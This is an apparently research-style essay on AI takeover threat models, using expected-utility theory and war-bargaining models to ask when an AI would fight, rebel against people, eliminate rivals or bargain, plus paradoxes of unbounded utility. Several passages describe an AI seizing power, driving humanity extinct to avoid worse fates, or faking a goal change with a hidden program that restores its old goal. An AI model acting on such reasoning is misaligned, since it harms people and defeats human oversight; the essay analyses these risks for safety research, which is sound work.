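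A system might instead round a chance of 10^-20 down to zero. Such rounding protects people from an AI that is very unlikely to win, but here it puts them at risk. If the AI ignores strange physics and n is far above what the universe can hold, its utility is linear in everything within reach, so it will take the 10% chance. The exceptions then include every n above the universe's capacity, as well as the ordinary paperclip maximiser. Shulman's class of exceptions is narrow only if AIs take very small probabilities seriously and research has steeply diminishing returns.

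Diminishing returns are a more ordinary and stronger reason to expect caution. As Yass notes, an agent does the best thing it can at each stage, and the best projects tend to run out, so each further unit of resources usually achieves less. This applies to an agent with varied or exhaustible projects, but not to one that wants as many as possible of something it can make from any matter, using about the same amount of resources for each.

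### Trade and larger worlds

Resources might also keep their value because an agent can use them to influence places much bigger than our universe. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) considers the possibility that much richer universes contain simulations of ours. A superintelligence might escape into one of them, or affect what happens there through its choices here. Dai also recalls having argued earlier that someone who values every additional life equally should have been willing to trade away power in this universe for power in universes with far more resources.

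These two ideas imply different curves for the value of extra resources. Dai expects a superintelligence to use some fraction of our universe's resources for the reasoning and computation needed to search for a richer one. Past some point, more resources may hardly help the search, as with the physics experiments. But in a trade, each extra galaxy could bring a little more influence elsewhere, so its value needn't fall.

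An agent whose utility curve bends can also become less cautious in a larger world. Suppose the logarithmic agent cares equally about resources wherever they are, and expects to have 10^60 units in other universes whatever happens in this one. An extra 10^50 units would increase its total by only one part in ten billion. Its curve is almost straight over such a small range, so a 1% chance of 10^50 units, which was worth about two units before, is now worth about 10^48.

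The agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.01w) would still sell that chance for about one unit. Its function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the only kind of risk aversion under which an agent takes the same bets however rich it is. Forethought gives this as one reason to train AIs towards CARA, since such an AI wouldn't become more inclined to rebel as it got richer.

Sandberg and Manheim admit that they can't refute the suggestion that our physics is wrong, but they observe that scientific progress usually refines earlier theories rather than discarding them, and that new physics has tended to impose stricter limits. Relativity, for example, allows fewer kinds of motion than classical mechanics does. They also argue that other universes are irrelevant to our decisions if our decisions can't affect them, and they cite the objection that universes of the kind Dai has in mind are unreachable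 and that no observation could show that they don't exist.

These replies are good reasons to assign low probabilities, but not zero. Sandberg and Manheim themselves think it reasonable to give a very small probability to physics that permits infinite value. They do propose a cut-off, under which an agent can ignore a probability when making decisions if no possible evidence could convince it that the event had happened. But they put the strongest possible evidence at odds of about e^(10^123) to 1, so Salamon's 10^-20 is far above this cut-off.

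They also argue that a common reason for being risk-neutral fails here. If someone can repeat a favourable gamble many times, the risk of losing overall shrinks, but nobody can repeat a gamble on which laws of physics hold. This is a good reply to a person who is wondering whether to be risk-neutral, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, whose risk neutrality comes from what it wants and doesn't depend on repeating gambles.

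Dai was unsure whether the hope of influencing richer universes is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly doesn't exist. The essay recommends becoming better at philosophy before acting on any of this. An AI that followed that advice might want safety and time to think more than conquest, at least at first.

### When there is no limit to how bad things can get

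When an agent's utility has no lower limit, the prospect of a bad enough defeat can deter it from fighting, however valuable the prize. But if leaving a rival alone could lead to something just as bad, the missing lower limit can be a reason to fight.

In both cases, if a catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh everything else at stake, the agent chooses between peace and fighting by which makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of causing it in peacetime, and the agent has a 5% chance of winning a fight and so preventing it. If a failed attack leaves the rival's chance at 1%, fighting reduces the risk to 0.95%, so the agent attacks even though it will probably lose. If a failed attack provokes the rival and doubles that chance to 2%, fighting raises the risk to 1.9%, so the agent keeps the peace.

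Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score, p, is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p). No number of blue paperclips can take this above 1, but 2,000 red ones and no blue ones give a utility of about minus 485 million. The AI will therefore give up a near-certain gain in blue paperclips, however large, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

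Such an AI may cooperate even when seizing power would make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, 2,000 red paperclips, which the AI would prevent completely if it took over. A rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, so it would cut the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but it also has a 51% chance of being paid enough to make 394 blue paperclips. That leaves a 9.8% chance of the catastrophe with no payment and a 10.2% chance of the catastrophe softened by payment. The AI cooperates because it cares so much about softening the worst outcome.

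The margin in this example is thin, because the AI cooperates only if the payment is worth more than about 393 paperclips. The AI must also still be able to spend the payment in the worlds where the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe is a rival's victory, and the rival then destroys whatever the AI has made, the payment can't make that outcome less bad. Cooperation then has a 20% chance of the worst outcome, against 10% for rebellion, so no payment would be enough. Thornley and MacAskill think that getting paid will very likely let an AI reduce the harm, for example by pursuing its goals on a small scale in the near term. That seems plausible for most of the dangers an AI might fear, but less so for an all-out war in which the winner takes everything.

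An AI with admirable goals could be dangerous for the same reason. If it cares only about human welfare, and its utility is bounded above but not below, then a tiny chance of a hellish future can outweigh any amount of happiness. Thornley and MacAskill warn that it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out even worse fates. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of simply maximising welfare, and to constrain any such goal by respect for rules, laws and human instructions.

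## When such an agent would fight its rivals and when it would bargain

An agent that always wants more resources doesn't have to hate its rivals to want them powerless. We can set out the reasoning in steps, and call it the elimination argument:

1. The agent's utility rises with every unit of resources it controls.
2. The stock within reach is finite, so the agent goes without whatever a rival holds.
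3. A rival that survives can grow, and later take back what the agent has won.
4. So the agent likes no outcome better than total victory, which leaves every rival powerless.
5. If the agent's utility is unbounded, that prize can be large enough to outweigh any risk of defeat, so the agent fights.

An agent loses out when a rival holds resources only if the two want different things. Two AIs that both want as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, have nothing to fight over. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser have a reason to fight over steel, unless one of them gains more by trading with the other than by taking its steel.

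A rival with a small share can still be a large threat to a patient agent. Suppose the agent holds 99% of everything, and the rival has a one-in-a-thousand chance each century of ending the agent's control. The agent then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying in control for a million years. It would give up far more than 1% of its resources to end that risk. If the agent can permanently disarm the rival, it doesn't need to kill it.

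The last step is the weak point, because an agent that likes total victory best may still prefer a deal to a war. Its rival also has something to lose and can offer a share of the prize. But we should first ask how many agents would want power at all.

### Do most agents want power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asked how well we can predict that an agent will seek power if we know nothing about its goals. In the model, an agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. A random draw fixes how much the agent values each outcome. The draw favours no outcome over another, can produce any utility function, and almost never produces an agent that finds all outcomes equally good. An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

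If one position offers every lottery that another does, and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range of options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Staying alive is the simplest example, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could usually have had by surviving and doing nothing.

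Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that power is trivially useful under some definitions. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but informative, including the result that agents will give up other things for power. A more serious limit is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent facing ten outcomes can have one of two abilities. The first rules out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second raises any single outcome's chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless will rule out the worthless one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless will raise the chance of the perfect one, for an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which ability confers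 more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents choose.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most of these agents, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. In a world of many powers, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power and seeking it is risky, the same results may be little help in predicting what AIs will do.

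All utilities in this model lie between 0 and 1, so an agent doesn't need an unbounded function to want power. An unbounded function might change how much risk the agent accepts, but Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when its chances are poor and failure would leave it much worse off. He also leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that the group will accept whatever toppings any one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. This supports the elimination argument as far as the claim that an agent would want its rivals to be powerless, although nobody has yet proved the general case.

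### Why a share of the prize beats a war for all of it

Suppose two agents want the same prize, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would destroy 20% of it. Each agent's utility is linear, equal to the share of the original prize it gets, so each expects to get half of 80%, or 40%, by fighting. Both would do better by agreeing to any split strictly between 40:60 and 60:40, because each would then get more than 40%.

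This is a version of an argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than $30. Fearon objected that earlier theories explained why a war might look worth its losses, but not why two sides that both expected those losses failed to find a deal that avoided them.

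For the general case, let A's chance of winning be p, and let war destroy a fraction c of the prize. A expects p(1 − c) from war and B expects (1 − p)(1 − c). If A gets a share x in a deal, B gets 1 − x, and both prefer the deal whenever

p(1 − c) < x < p(1 − c) + c.

Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c, the fraction that war would destroy. If A has an 80% chance of winning and c is 20%, A will insist on more than 64% and can get at most 84%. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, c is zero, so the AI wanted more than half the universe when its chance of a successful rebellion was 50%.

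When the safe alternative to fighting is a share of the prize, it grows with the prize, so even a very large prize may not make an unbounded agent fight. The claim that a large enough prize always does depends on the alternative staying fixed. Suppose a fight would destroy 20% of the prize and the agent is offered half. It would fight only if its chance of winning were above 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, whether the prize was a hundred paperclips or 10^50.

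### Agents that would rather flip a coin

Fearon assumed that each side was risk-neutral or risk-averse. The table shows what happens with three unbounded utility functions when both agents have the same function, each is equally likely to win, and war destroys 20% of a prize of size 1.

| Utility of a share w | Even split | Coin flip for everything | War | Splits that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
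| √w | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 20:80 to 80:20 |
| w | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 40:60 to 60:40 |
| w² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 | none |

Two agents with square-root utility like the even split best, and the range of deals they would accept is three times as wide as for the linear pair. Two agents with squared utility would rather go to war than divide the prize equally. No other division would satisfy both, because each would need about 57% of the prize to match what it expects from fighting. But both would rather flip a coin for the whole prize than fight, because the coin gives each the same chance of winning as the war does and doesn't destroy anything.

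Powell (2006) used this point to correct Fearon in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Whatever the shape of the two sides' utility curves, both will prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction to war, as long as both want more of the prize. An appetite for risk can therefore rule out every split of the prize without making war the best option. An agent that enjoys hurting its rival is an exception, because it sees the destruction as partly a benefit. The lottery still gives one side everything and the other nothing, so it ends in total victory without a war.

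A bold agent can also divide the prize with a more cautious one. For example, the bold agent's utility might be the square of the amount it receives, and the cautious agent's the square root. If each is equally likely to win a fight, and fighting destroys 20% of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the bold agent between 57% and 80% of the prize to fighting.

Bets could help even with a linear agent that is swayed by small chances of enormous prizes. The earlier AI saw a one-in-a-million chance that the universe would yield 10^70 paperclips instead of 10^50, and that chance accounts for nearly all its expected utility. People could offer it everything if the universe turns out to be that large and nothing otherwise. The AI would value this offer almost twice as highly as half of whatever there is, and people would almost certainly keep everything. But once the AI learned that it had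 lost the bet, it would have no reason of its own to accept the result.

Coin flips have the same defect. An agent with squared utility that loses the toss gets nothing if it honours the agreement and an expected utility of 0.32 if it fights. The toss therefore won't prevent a fight unless something forces the loser to comply or the loser has already given up its weapons.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

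Some prizes can't be divided. Fearon's example is the Spanish throne in the nineteenth century, which only one prince could occupy. If neither side will accept the other's candidate, there seems to be no deal that both prefer to war.

Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars. Sides can pay each other, link one dispute to another, or take turns, and Mafia families have reportedly shared out construction contracts by lottery. Nobody seems to have proposed that two kings take turns on the Spanish throne, but the obstacle was what people at home would tolerate. Powell went further and argued that an indivisible prize never rules out a deal, since both sides would always do better with a lottery that gave them the same odds as the war. In his account, a deal is ruled out because nobody can make the loser comply.

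AIs might disagree about indivisible things too, such as which goal to give a successor they build together. But a paperclip maximiser mostly wants matter and energy, which can be divided in almost any proportion.

### Not knowing how strong the other side is

A deal can also fail because the sides disagree about who would win. If both of Fearon's players are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war over $100, and no division gives both that much. If war destroys 20% of the prize, two linear agents can't agree on a split even when each puts its own chance of winning at only 65%, because each then expects 52% of the prize from fighting.

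Fearon argues that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but both have a reason to bluff.

Suppose an AI's chance of winning a war against people over some prize is either 30% or 70%, and only the AI knows which. People think the two equally likely, and each side's utility is linear in its share of the prize. War would destroy 20% of the prize, so a weak AI will settle for just over 24% of it, and a strong one for just over 56%. If people offer 56%, they avoid war and keep 44%. If they offer 24%, half the time the AI is weak and accepts, leaving them 76%, and half the time it is strong and fights, leaving them 24% on average. The low offer therefore gives them an average of 50%, so they make it, and there is an even chance of war. A strong AI can't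 prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same.

The shape of the utility curve also affects how much risk of war an agent will accept when it doesn't know whom it is facing. If people's utility is the square root of their share, the generous offer gives them a utility of 0.66 and the low one 0.57, so they make the generous offer and there is no war. A risk-neutral agent makes offers that sometimes fail, and one whose curve bends upwards will do so even when the risk of war is much higher.

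Powell thinks that political scientists have relied too heavily on this explanation. Fighting reveals strength, yet many civil wars last for decades. Learning more about an opponent's aims can also show that no lasting deal is available. In 1939, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

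### Promises that lose their force

Two sides may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal. Suppose people have a 60% chance of defeating an AI today, but will have only a 20% chance in a year. Both sides are patient and value resources linearly, and a war at either date would destroy 20% of all resources. The AI could offer to take 40% for ever. Both sides would prefer this to fighting now, which is worth 48% to people and 32% to the AI. But in a year the AI could expect 64% from a war, so it would demand at least that much, leaving people with 36% at most. People can foresee this, and they attack now because 36% is less than the 48% they expect from fighting today.

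In Powell's analysis, patient sides fight when the rise in one side's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − c, is greater than c, where c is the fraction lost to fighting. If that loss is 20%, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars over territory that strengthens its owner, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because giving up such territory invites further demands.

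The elimination argument relies on the same fear, that a surviving rival will grow and return. The fear is reasonable, but it leads to war only if the rival can grow much stronger quickly and can't commit to not using its new strength. These conditions don't depend on unbounded utility. In Powell's model, the two sides fight over a prize of fixed size, and either could have a utility function whose maximum is the value of the whole prize.

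An agent may also fight because armed peace takes too many resources. Most models leave out what each side spends on defence. Powell adds that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its enemy for ever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. For instance, suppose two evenly matched linear agents divide everything equally, but each must spend 30% of its share on defence. Each has 35% of the total left to use. If a war would destroy 20% of the total and free the winner from any need for defence, each expects 40% on average from fighting. With even odds, war is better than armed peace for these agents whenever defence takes a larger fraction than war would destroy. Both would do better still if they disarmed and used their full halves, but each would need to be sure that the other had disarmed.

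Even in a war, the sides might stop short of trying to eliminate each other. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) describes a game in which each side scores 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks it at least 50% likely that its opponent will too. Human enemies have coordinated on restraint by using conspicuous limits, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, which would leave fewer such limits for both sides to recognise.

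### Would AIs find it easier to make peace?

AIs might be able to avoid some of these failures. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that they could make copies of themselves and let a rival inspect the copies, which would expose a bluff. To enforce a treaty, they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, and hand control to that successor.

Inspection can be dangerous when the secret is a weapon that works only while the other side doesn't know about it. An AI with such a weapon might disclose it only to a rival that has already committed not to exploit the information and to base the settlement on the strength that the inspection reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proved in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that, under certain conditions, agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments can,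 without a mediator, reach an outcome that can't be improved for everyone at once.

Clifton gives several reasons why this may not be enough. AIs may be able to start a destructive war some time before they can inspect each other's workings or design a trustworthy successor. An AI that pauses to make itself transparent may fall behind one that doesn't. The willingness of a whole civilisation of AIs to fight may depend on too many things to be summarised by any inspection. A rival would also need evidence that the copy it was inspecting was genuine.

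Better commitments can even make matters worse. If two agents each commit to accepting no less than 60% before either learns what the other has done, neither can back down. Clifton suggests adding a clause that requires another round of bargaining when commitments clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports conditions under which agents would choose fallback arrangements that leave each at least as well off as if it had conceded everything. But the results rest on assumptions that the center's researchers want to relax or understand better.

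These tools also work best between AIs. People can't offer copies of themselves for inspection or build a successor that is bound to keep their word. Goldstein thinks war between AIs and humanity is more likely than the bargaining model suggests, partly because no one can tell from an AI's scores on ability tests how likely it is to win a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People may also be so sure that AIs are docile that they see no need to bargain.

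Power could shift further and faster than it does between states, because AIs may gain new abilities suddenly or improve themselves. The most obvious compromises are also unstable, because letting an AI improve itself would strengthen it in the next negotiation, and having it accept an off-switch would weaken it. One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap how fast AI capabilities grow. Under Powell's condition, there would be a deal both sides could trust if the AI's chances of winning rose slowly enough.

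### Changing one's own goal to get a better deal

A paperclip maximiser would normally protect its goal. But when it bargains with rivals who can see what it wants and would treat it better for wanting something else, changing its goal may lead to more paperclips. Omohundro noted in *The Basic AI Drives* that an agent might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, to deter attackers who could verify that the change was real.

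The same method can make a promise believable. Suppose the AI in the earlier example, whose chance of winning is about to double, rewrites itself so that it ranks taking more than its agreed 40% as the worst possible outcome. People then have no reason to attack while they are strong. The AI gains from the change by its original standard, because 40% is better than the 32% it expected from fighting.

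Two AIs could go further and adopt a shared goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both switch to maximising the number of paperclips plus the number of staples. If staples take 1% fewer resources to make, they will make only staples, and the paperclip maximiser will get no paperclips. They could instead maximise √paperclips + √staples, which is concave although their original utility functions were linear. They would then make roughly equal numbers of each.

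An agent that wants to bargain harder has the opposite incentive. Two agents with square-root utility could agree on any split that gives each of them between 20% and 80%. If one visibly changes its utility to w², it will no longer accept less than about 57%, and its rival will still prefer conceding that much to fighting. The first agent has probably done well by its original utility function. But if both change, no split will satisfy them, and they must flip a coin or fight. Competition could therefore make cautious agents bolder, even though all of them would be safer if none changed.

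This depends on rivals being able to observe the change and believe that it will last. An AI would do even better by faking the change, or by hiding a program that later restores the old goal, so its rivals will demand strong evidence. An AI with no serious rival has no reason to change its goal, so people can't rely on this mechanism once an AI is far stronger than they are.

### What the weaker side gets

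A rational agent with unbounded utility may therefore prefer a deal to a war, but the deal may not be generous. In Powell's model, one side makes a single offer that the other can take or refuse, so the side making the offer gives the other only what it would expect from fighting. If the weaker side has a 1% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the prize, the stronger side offers it 0.8%. The weaker side could hold out for as much as 20.8%, since neither side would do better by fighting. But a war against a nearly helpless opponent probably destroys very little. If it destroys 0.1% of the prize, the bargaining range runs from 0.999% to 1.099%, so the weaker side gets about 1% however well it bargains.

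Caution makes the offer smaller still. If the weaker side has square-root utility, a 1% chance of everything is worth no more to it than 0.01% for certain, so the stronger side need offer only a ten-thousandth of the prize. People are probably more cautious than a linear agent about losing everything, and an AI that knew this would offer them less. (The same arithmetic lies behind Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs small sums to cooperate while people are still the stronger side.)

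A ten-thousandth of a universe with ten billion reachable galaxies is a million galaxies, which most people would consider enough, but they may struggle to keep it. If the AI grows more powerful until people's chance of winning falls from 1% to one in a billion, it can reopen the deal, and a linear AI would gain by doing so. Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's, and compares much stronger ones to people who step on anthills. People don't negotiate with ants because ants can't do them much harm in a fight.

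People would therefore get the best terms by settling while the odds are still close to even. But if everyone expects AIs to grow much stronger, that is also when people have the least reason to trust an AI's promise and the most reason to strike first.

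## Whether consistent preferences can be unbounded

The takeover threshold compares the utilities of victory, defeat and a safe alternative, so it works only if each has a finite utility. When utility has no upper limit, some gambles have no finite expected utility. The oldest example is the St Petersburg lottery, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins a prize worth 2^n units of utility. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2^n, so each possible number of tosses adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. The total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite, even though every prize is finite and the player has a 3/4 chance of winning 4 units or less.

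Suppose a paperclip maximiser has defeated its rivals and can safely make 10^50 paperclips. Someone then credibly offers it a ticket that pays 2^n paperclips if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. The expected prize is infinite, so the maximiser would give up its total victory for the ticket. It would come out ahead only if the first 166 tosses all landed tails, which has a chance of about 10^-50.

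The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, in which the prizes were coins. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer suggested two solutions, that a sensible man has no use for more than 10 or 20 million coins, and that utility might rise with the square root of money. With square-root utility and prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the game has an expected utility of about 1.71, so it is as good as about 2.9 coins for certain. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of money.

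Only the solution with a ceiling works in general. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that if utility has no ceiling, bigger prizes bring the paradox back. For example, if utility is √x, a prize of 4^n coins is worth 2^n units. With a ceiling, no prize can be worth 2^n units once 2^n passes the maximum.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. But if the agent gives even a tiny probability to the offer being honest, that probability multiplied by an infinite expected utility is still infinite. The problem arises even without an offer if the agent suspects that the world contains such a gamble. If it thinks that either fighting or keeping the peace could lead to one, both options have infinite expected utility. The threshold formula then subtracts one infinity from another, and the result is undefined.

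### A promise from a stranger

Pascal's mugging is a problem for unbounded utility functions even though it involves no infinite gamble. A stranger asks a paperclip maximiser for $10 and promises an enormous number of paperclips tomorrow. Suppose the agent could make 1,000 paperclips with the $10 and thinks there is a 10^-20 chance that the stranger is telling the truth. It pays if the stranger promises more than 10^23 paperclips. If it lowers the chance to 10^-30 because the promise is bigger, the stranger can promise 10^40. The agent can avoid being exploited this way only if the probability it assigns falls as fast as the promises grow, and some writers have proposed a "leverage penalty" on probabilities to ensure this.

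In principle, people could use this trick to hold off a hostile paperclip maximiser by promising it 10^200 paperclips if it leaves them alone. But the maximiser would have to think it had a better chance of getting such a prize by obeying them than by defeating them and searching for one itself.

Paying the stranger may be foolish, but it can be consistent. The gamble has two outcomes and a finite expected utility, and an agent can pay while meeting all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

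### Which axioms allow it

Those four conditions allow utility to be unbounded. They concern mixtures of two gambles at a time, and mixing ordinary outcomes this way a finite number of times never produces a St Petersburg lottery, which has infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that considers only gambles with finitely many outcomes can assign utility n to n paperclips and satisfy all four conditions.

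The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless concludes that the conditions imply a bound, because continuity rules out anything of infinite value. That follows only if the agent must rank the St Petersburg ticket and must rank it sensibly. An agent could meet all four conditions while treating the ticket as exactly as good as seven paperclips. It would then violate dominance, the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if it is sure to turn out at least as well. The ticket is sure to pay at least as much as a shortened game that ends after 100 tosses, which is worth 100 paperclips.

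Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that also cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, without requiring utility to be bounded. The axioms apply only to collections of gambles that all have finite expected utility, so they exclude the St Petersburg lottery.

The statistician Leonard Savage published a different set of axioms in 1954. Savage's agent ranks acts, which are ways of assigning an outcome to each possible state of the world. From this ranking we can work out both the agent's probabilities and its utilities. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) recounts that Fishburn and Savage later discovered that these axioms imply that utility is bounded, which Savage had not foreseen.

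We can see why with two separate St Petersburg tickets, A and B. Let B+ be ticket B with its smallest prize raised from 2 units to 3.

1. A is better than every prize that B+ could pay. One of Savage's axioms says that an act is at least as good as another if it is better than everything the other could yield. So A is at least as good as B+.
2. B+ is better than B, because it pays more in one case and the same in all the others.
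3. B is at least as good as A, for the same reason as in step 1.
4. So A is better than itself.

Wakker attributes the bound on utility to Savage's requirement that the agent rank every act we can describe. He proved that if we relax that requirement and keep Savage's other axioms, utility can be unbounded and the agent can still rank familiar gambles, such as normally distributed ones. *Utility need not be bounded* describes another revision of Savage's axioms, which allows unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games. An agent with unbounded utility can therefore be consistent if it can decline to rank some gambles.

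### A lottery that is better than itself

A contradiction also follows without this machinery, and even without assuming that the agent can compare every pair of gambles or that its preferences are transitive. A < B means that B is better than A. The proof needs three assumptions.

1. Nothing is better than itself.
2. There is a baseline outcome, O, and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. In terms of preferences, O < ½O + ½X₁, and X₁ < ½O + ½X₂, and X₂ < ½O + ½X₃, and so on. (The expression ½O + ½X₁ stands for an even chance of O or X₁.)
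3. If we replace every prize in a lottery with something better, and leave the probabilities alone, the lottery gets better. This is a form of dominance in which the prizes can themselves be gambles, and there can be infinitely many of them.

If utility is linear in paperclips, the outcomes can be 0, 3, 9, 27 paperclips and so on, because each number is less than half the next. Every other unbounded utility function has a similar series, though the prizes may have to grow much faster.

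Now consider the lottery

L = ½O + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₃ + …

By the second assumption, we can improve every prize. We replace O with an even chance of O or X₁, replace X₁ with an even chance of O or X₂, and so on down the list. Call the result M:

M = ½(½O + ½X₁) + ¼(½O + ½X₂) + ⅛(½O + ½X₃) + …

By the third assumption, L < M. In M, the chance of O is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + … = ½, the chance of X₁ is ½ × ½ = ¼, the chance of X₂ is ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on. These are the chances in L, so M is the same lottery as L. Therefore L < L, which contradicts the first assumption.

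### When outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad

The agent can avoid this contradiction by weakening the third assumption. For example, it might treat all lotteries with infinite expected utility as equally good, so that improving the prizes in one makes no difference. This isn't enough to avoid the contradiction if the agent's utility also has no lower limit.

Suppose each paperclip counts as +1 for the agent and each staple as −1, without limit. A lottery gives a ½ chance of 1 paperclip, a ¼ chance of 3 staples, a ⅛ chance of 9 paperclips, a 1/16 chance of 27 staples, and so on. We can group the prizes in pairs, starting with 1 paperclip and 3 staples. The paperclip is twice as likely as the staples, so the pair is worth ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3 = −⅓. The next pair is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 27 = −3. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the whole lottery should be worse than nothing.

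But we could also set the first paperclip aside and pair the 3 staples with the 9 paperclips. That pair is worth −⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 9 = +1, so it is better than nothing. All the later pairs and the paperclip we set aside are also better than nothing, so the whole lottery should be too.

This argument uses a weaker principle than the earlier proof, namely that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than some fixed outcome is itself worse than that outcome. It is very hard to see how a sensible agent could reject this principle. A similar problem arises if the prizes double instead of tripling. Every pair is then worth exactly nothing, so the whole lottery should be worth nothing too. But if we set the first paperclip aside, the rest of the lottery is worth nothing, so the whole lottery is worth a half-chance of a paperclip.

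The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek found the same difficulty in a lottery they called the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives an expected utility of 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, or about 0.69. In another order the same terms add up to half of that, and they can be reordered to give any total. Nover and Hájek imagine that someone has written the prizes on cards, dropped them, and stacked them again in a different order, which changes the expected utility without changing the game.

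A paperclip maximiser that can't do worse than zero paperclips escapes these further problems, though not the first proof.

### Ways to keep unbounded utility

If the agent treats all infinitely good gambles as equal or incomparable, it gives up dominance. It would see no gain in getting a free dollar in every possible world, or in doubling the probability of everything good. If it thinks every option carries some chance of a St Petersburg lottery, it has no reason to prefer defeating its rival to losing.

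Some philosophers have tried to restore the obvious choices. Mark Colyvan proposed that we compare two gambles case by case and take the expected value of the difference. If one ticket always pays one unit more than another, the expected difference is 1, so the agent prefers the ticket that pays more. But the method can't compare two games that each offer a St Petersburg ticket as a prize, in different cases and with different probabilities, because one case adds plus infinity to the expected difference and the other adds minus infinity.

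Perhaps the problem lies in how utilities and beliefs combine. All these proofs use lotteries whose prizes grow about as fast as their probabilities shrink, or faster. An agent can have unbounded utility and avoid such lotteries if it thinks extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, if its probability of getting 10^k paperclips is 100^-k, each possibility contributes a tenth as much as the one before, and the sum is finite. Its expected utility stays finite if it learns something it had thought possible, or mixes finitely many such gambles. On this view, the mistake in the proofs is to assume that an agent must be able to mix infinitely many gambles at once.

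One answer is that we have little reason to hold such beliefs. To keep the sum finite, the agent's probability that victory would yield a given number of paperclips must generally fall to less than a tenth of its previous value every time that number grows tenfold. But a universe ten times bigger isn't obviously ten times less likely, and a very large one can be simple to describe. Another answer is that preferences normally extend to imaginary cases. An agent that is certain it will never face lottery L can still ask whether it would want L, and having no preference about L is different from thinking L unlikely. This second answer matters more for a complete theory of rational preference than for predicting whether an agent will attack, which depends on the gambles the agent believes it faces.

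A stricter version of the same idea is that an agent should give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. The proofs then fail. But there seem to be infinitely many ways the universe could be, and if the agent considers only a finite list, one outcome on the list is the best. Its utility is unbounded only in the sense that the next list might contain something better. More drastically, the agent could give up probabilities and compare uncertain situations in some other way. It would then need a new theory of decision, and the takeover threshold would no longer apply to it, because that threshold is a probability.

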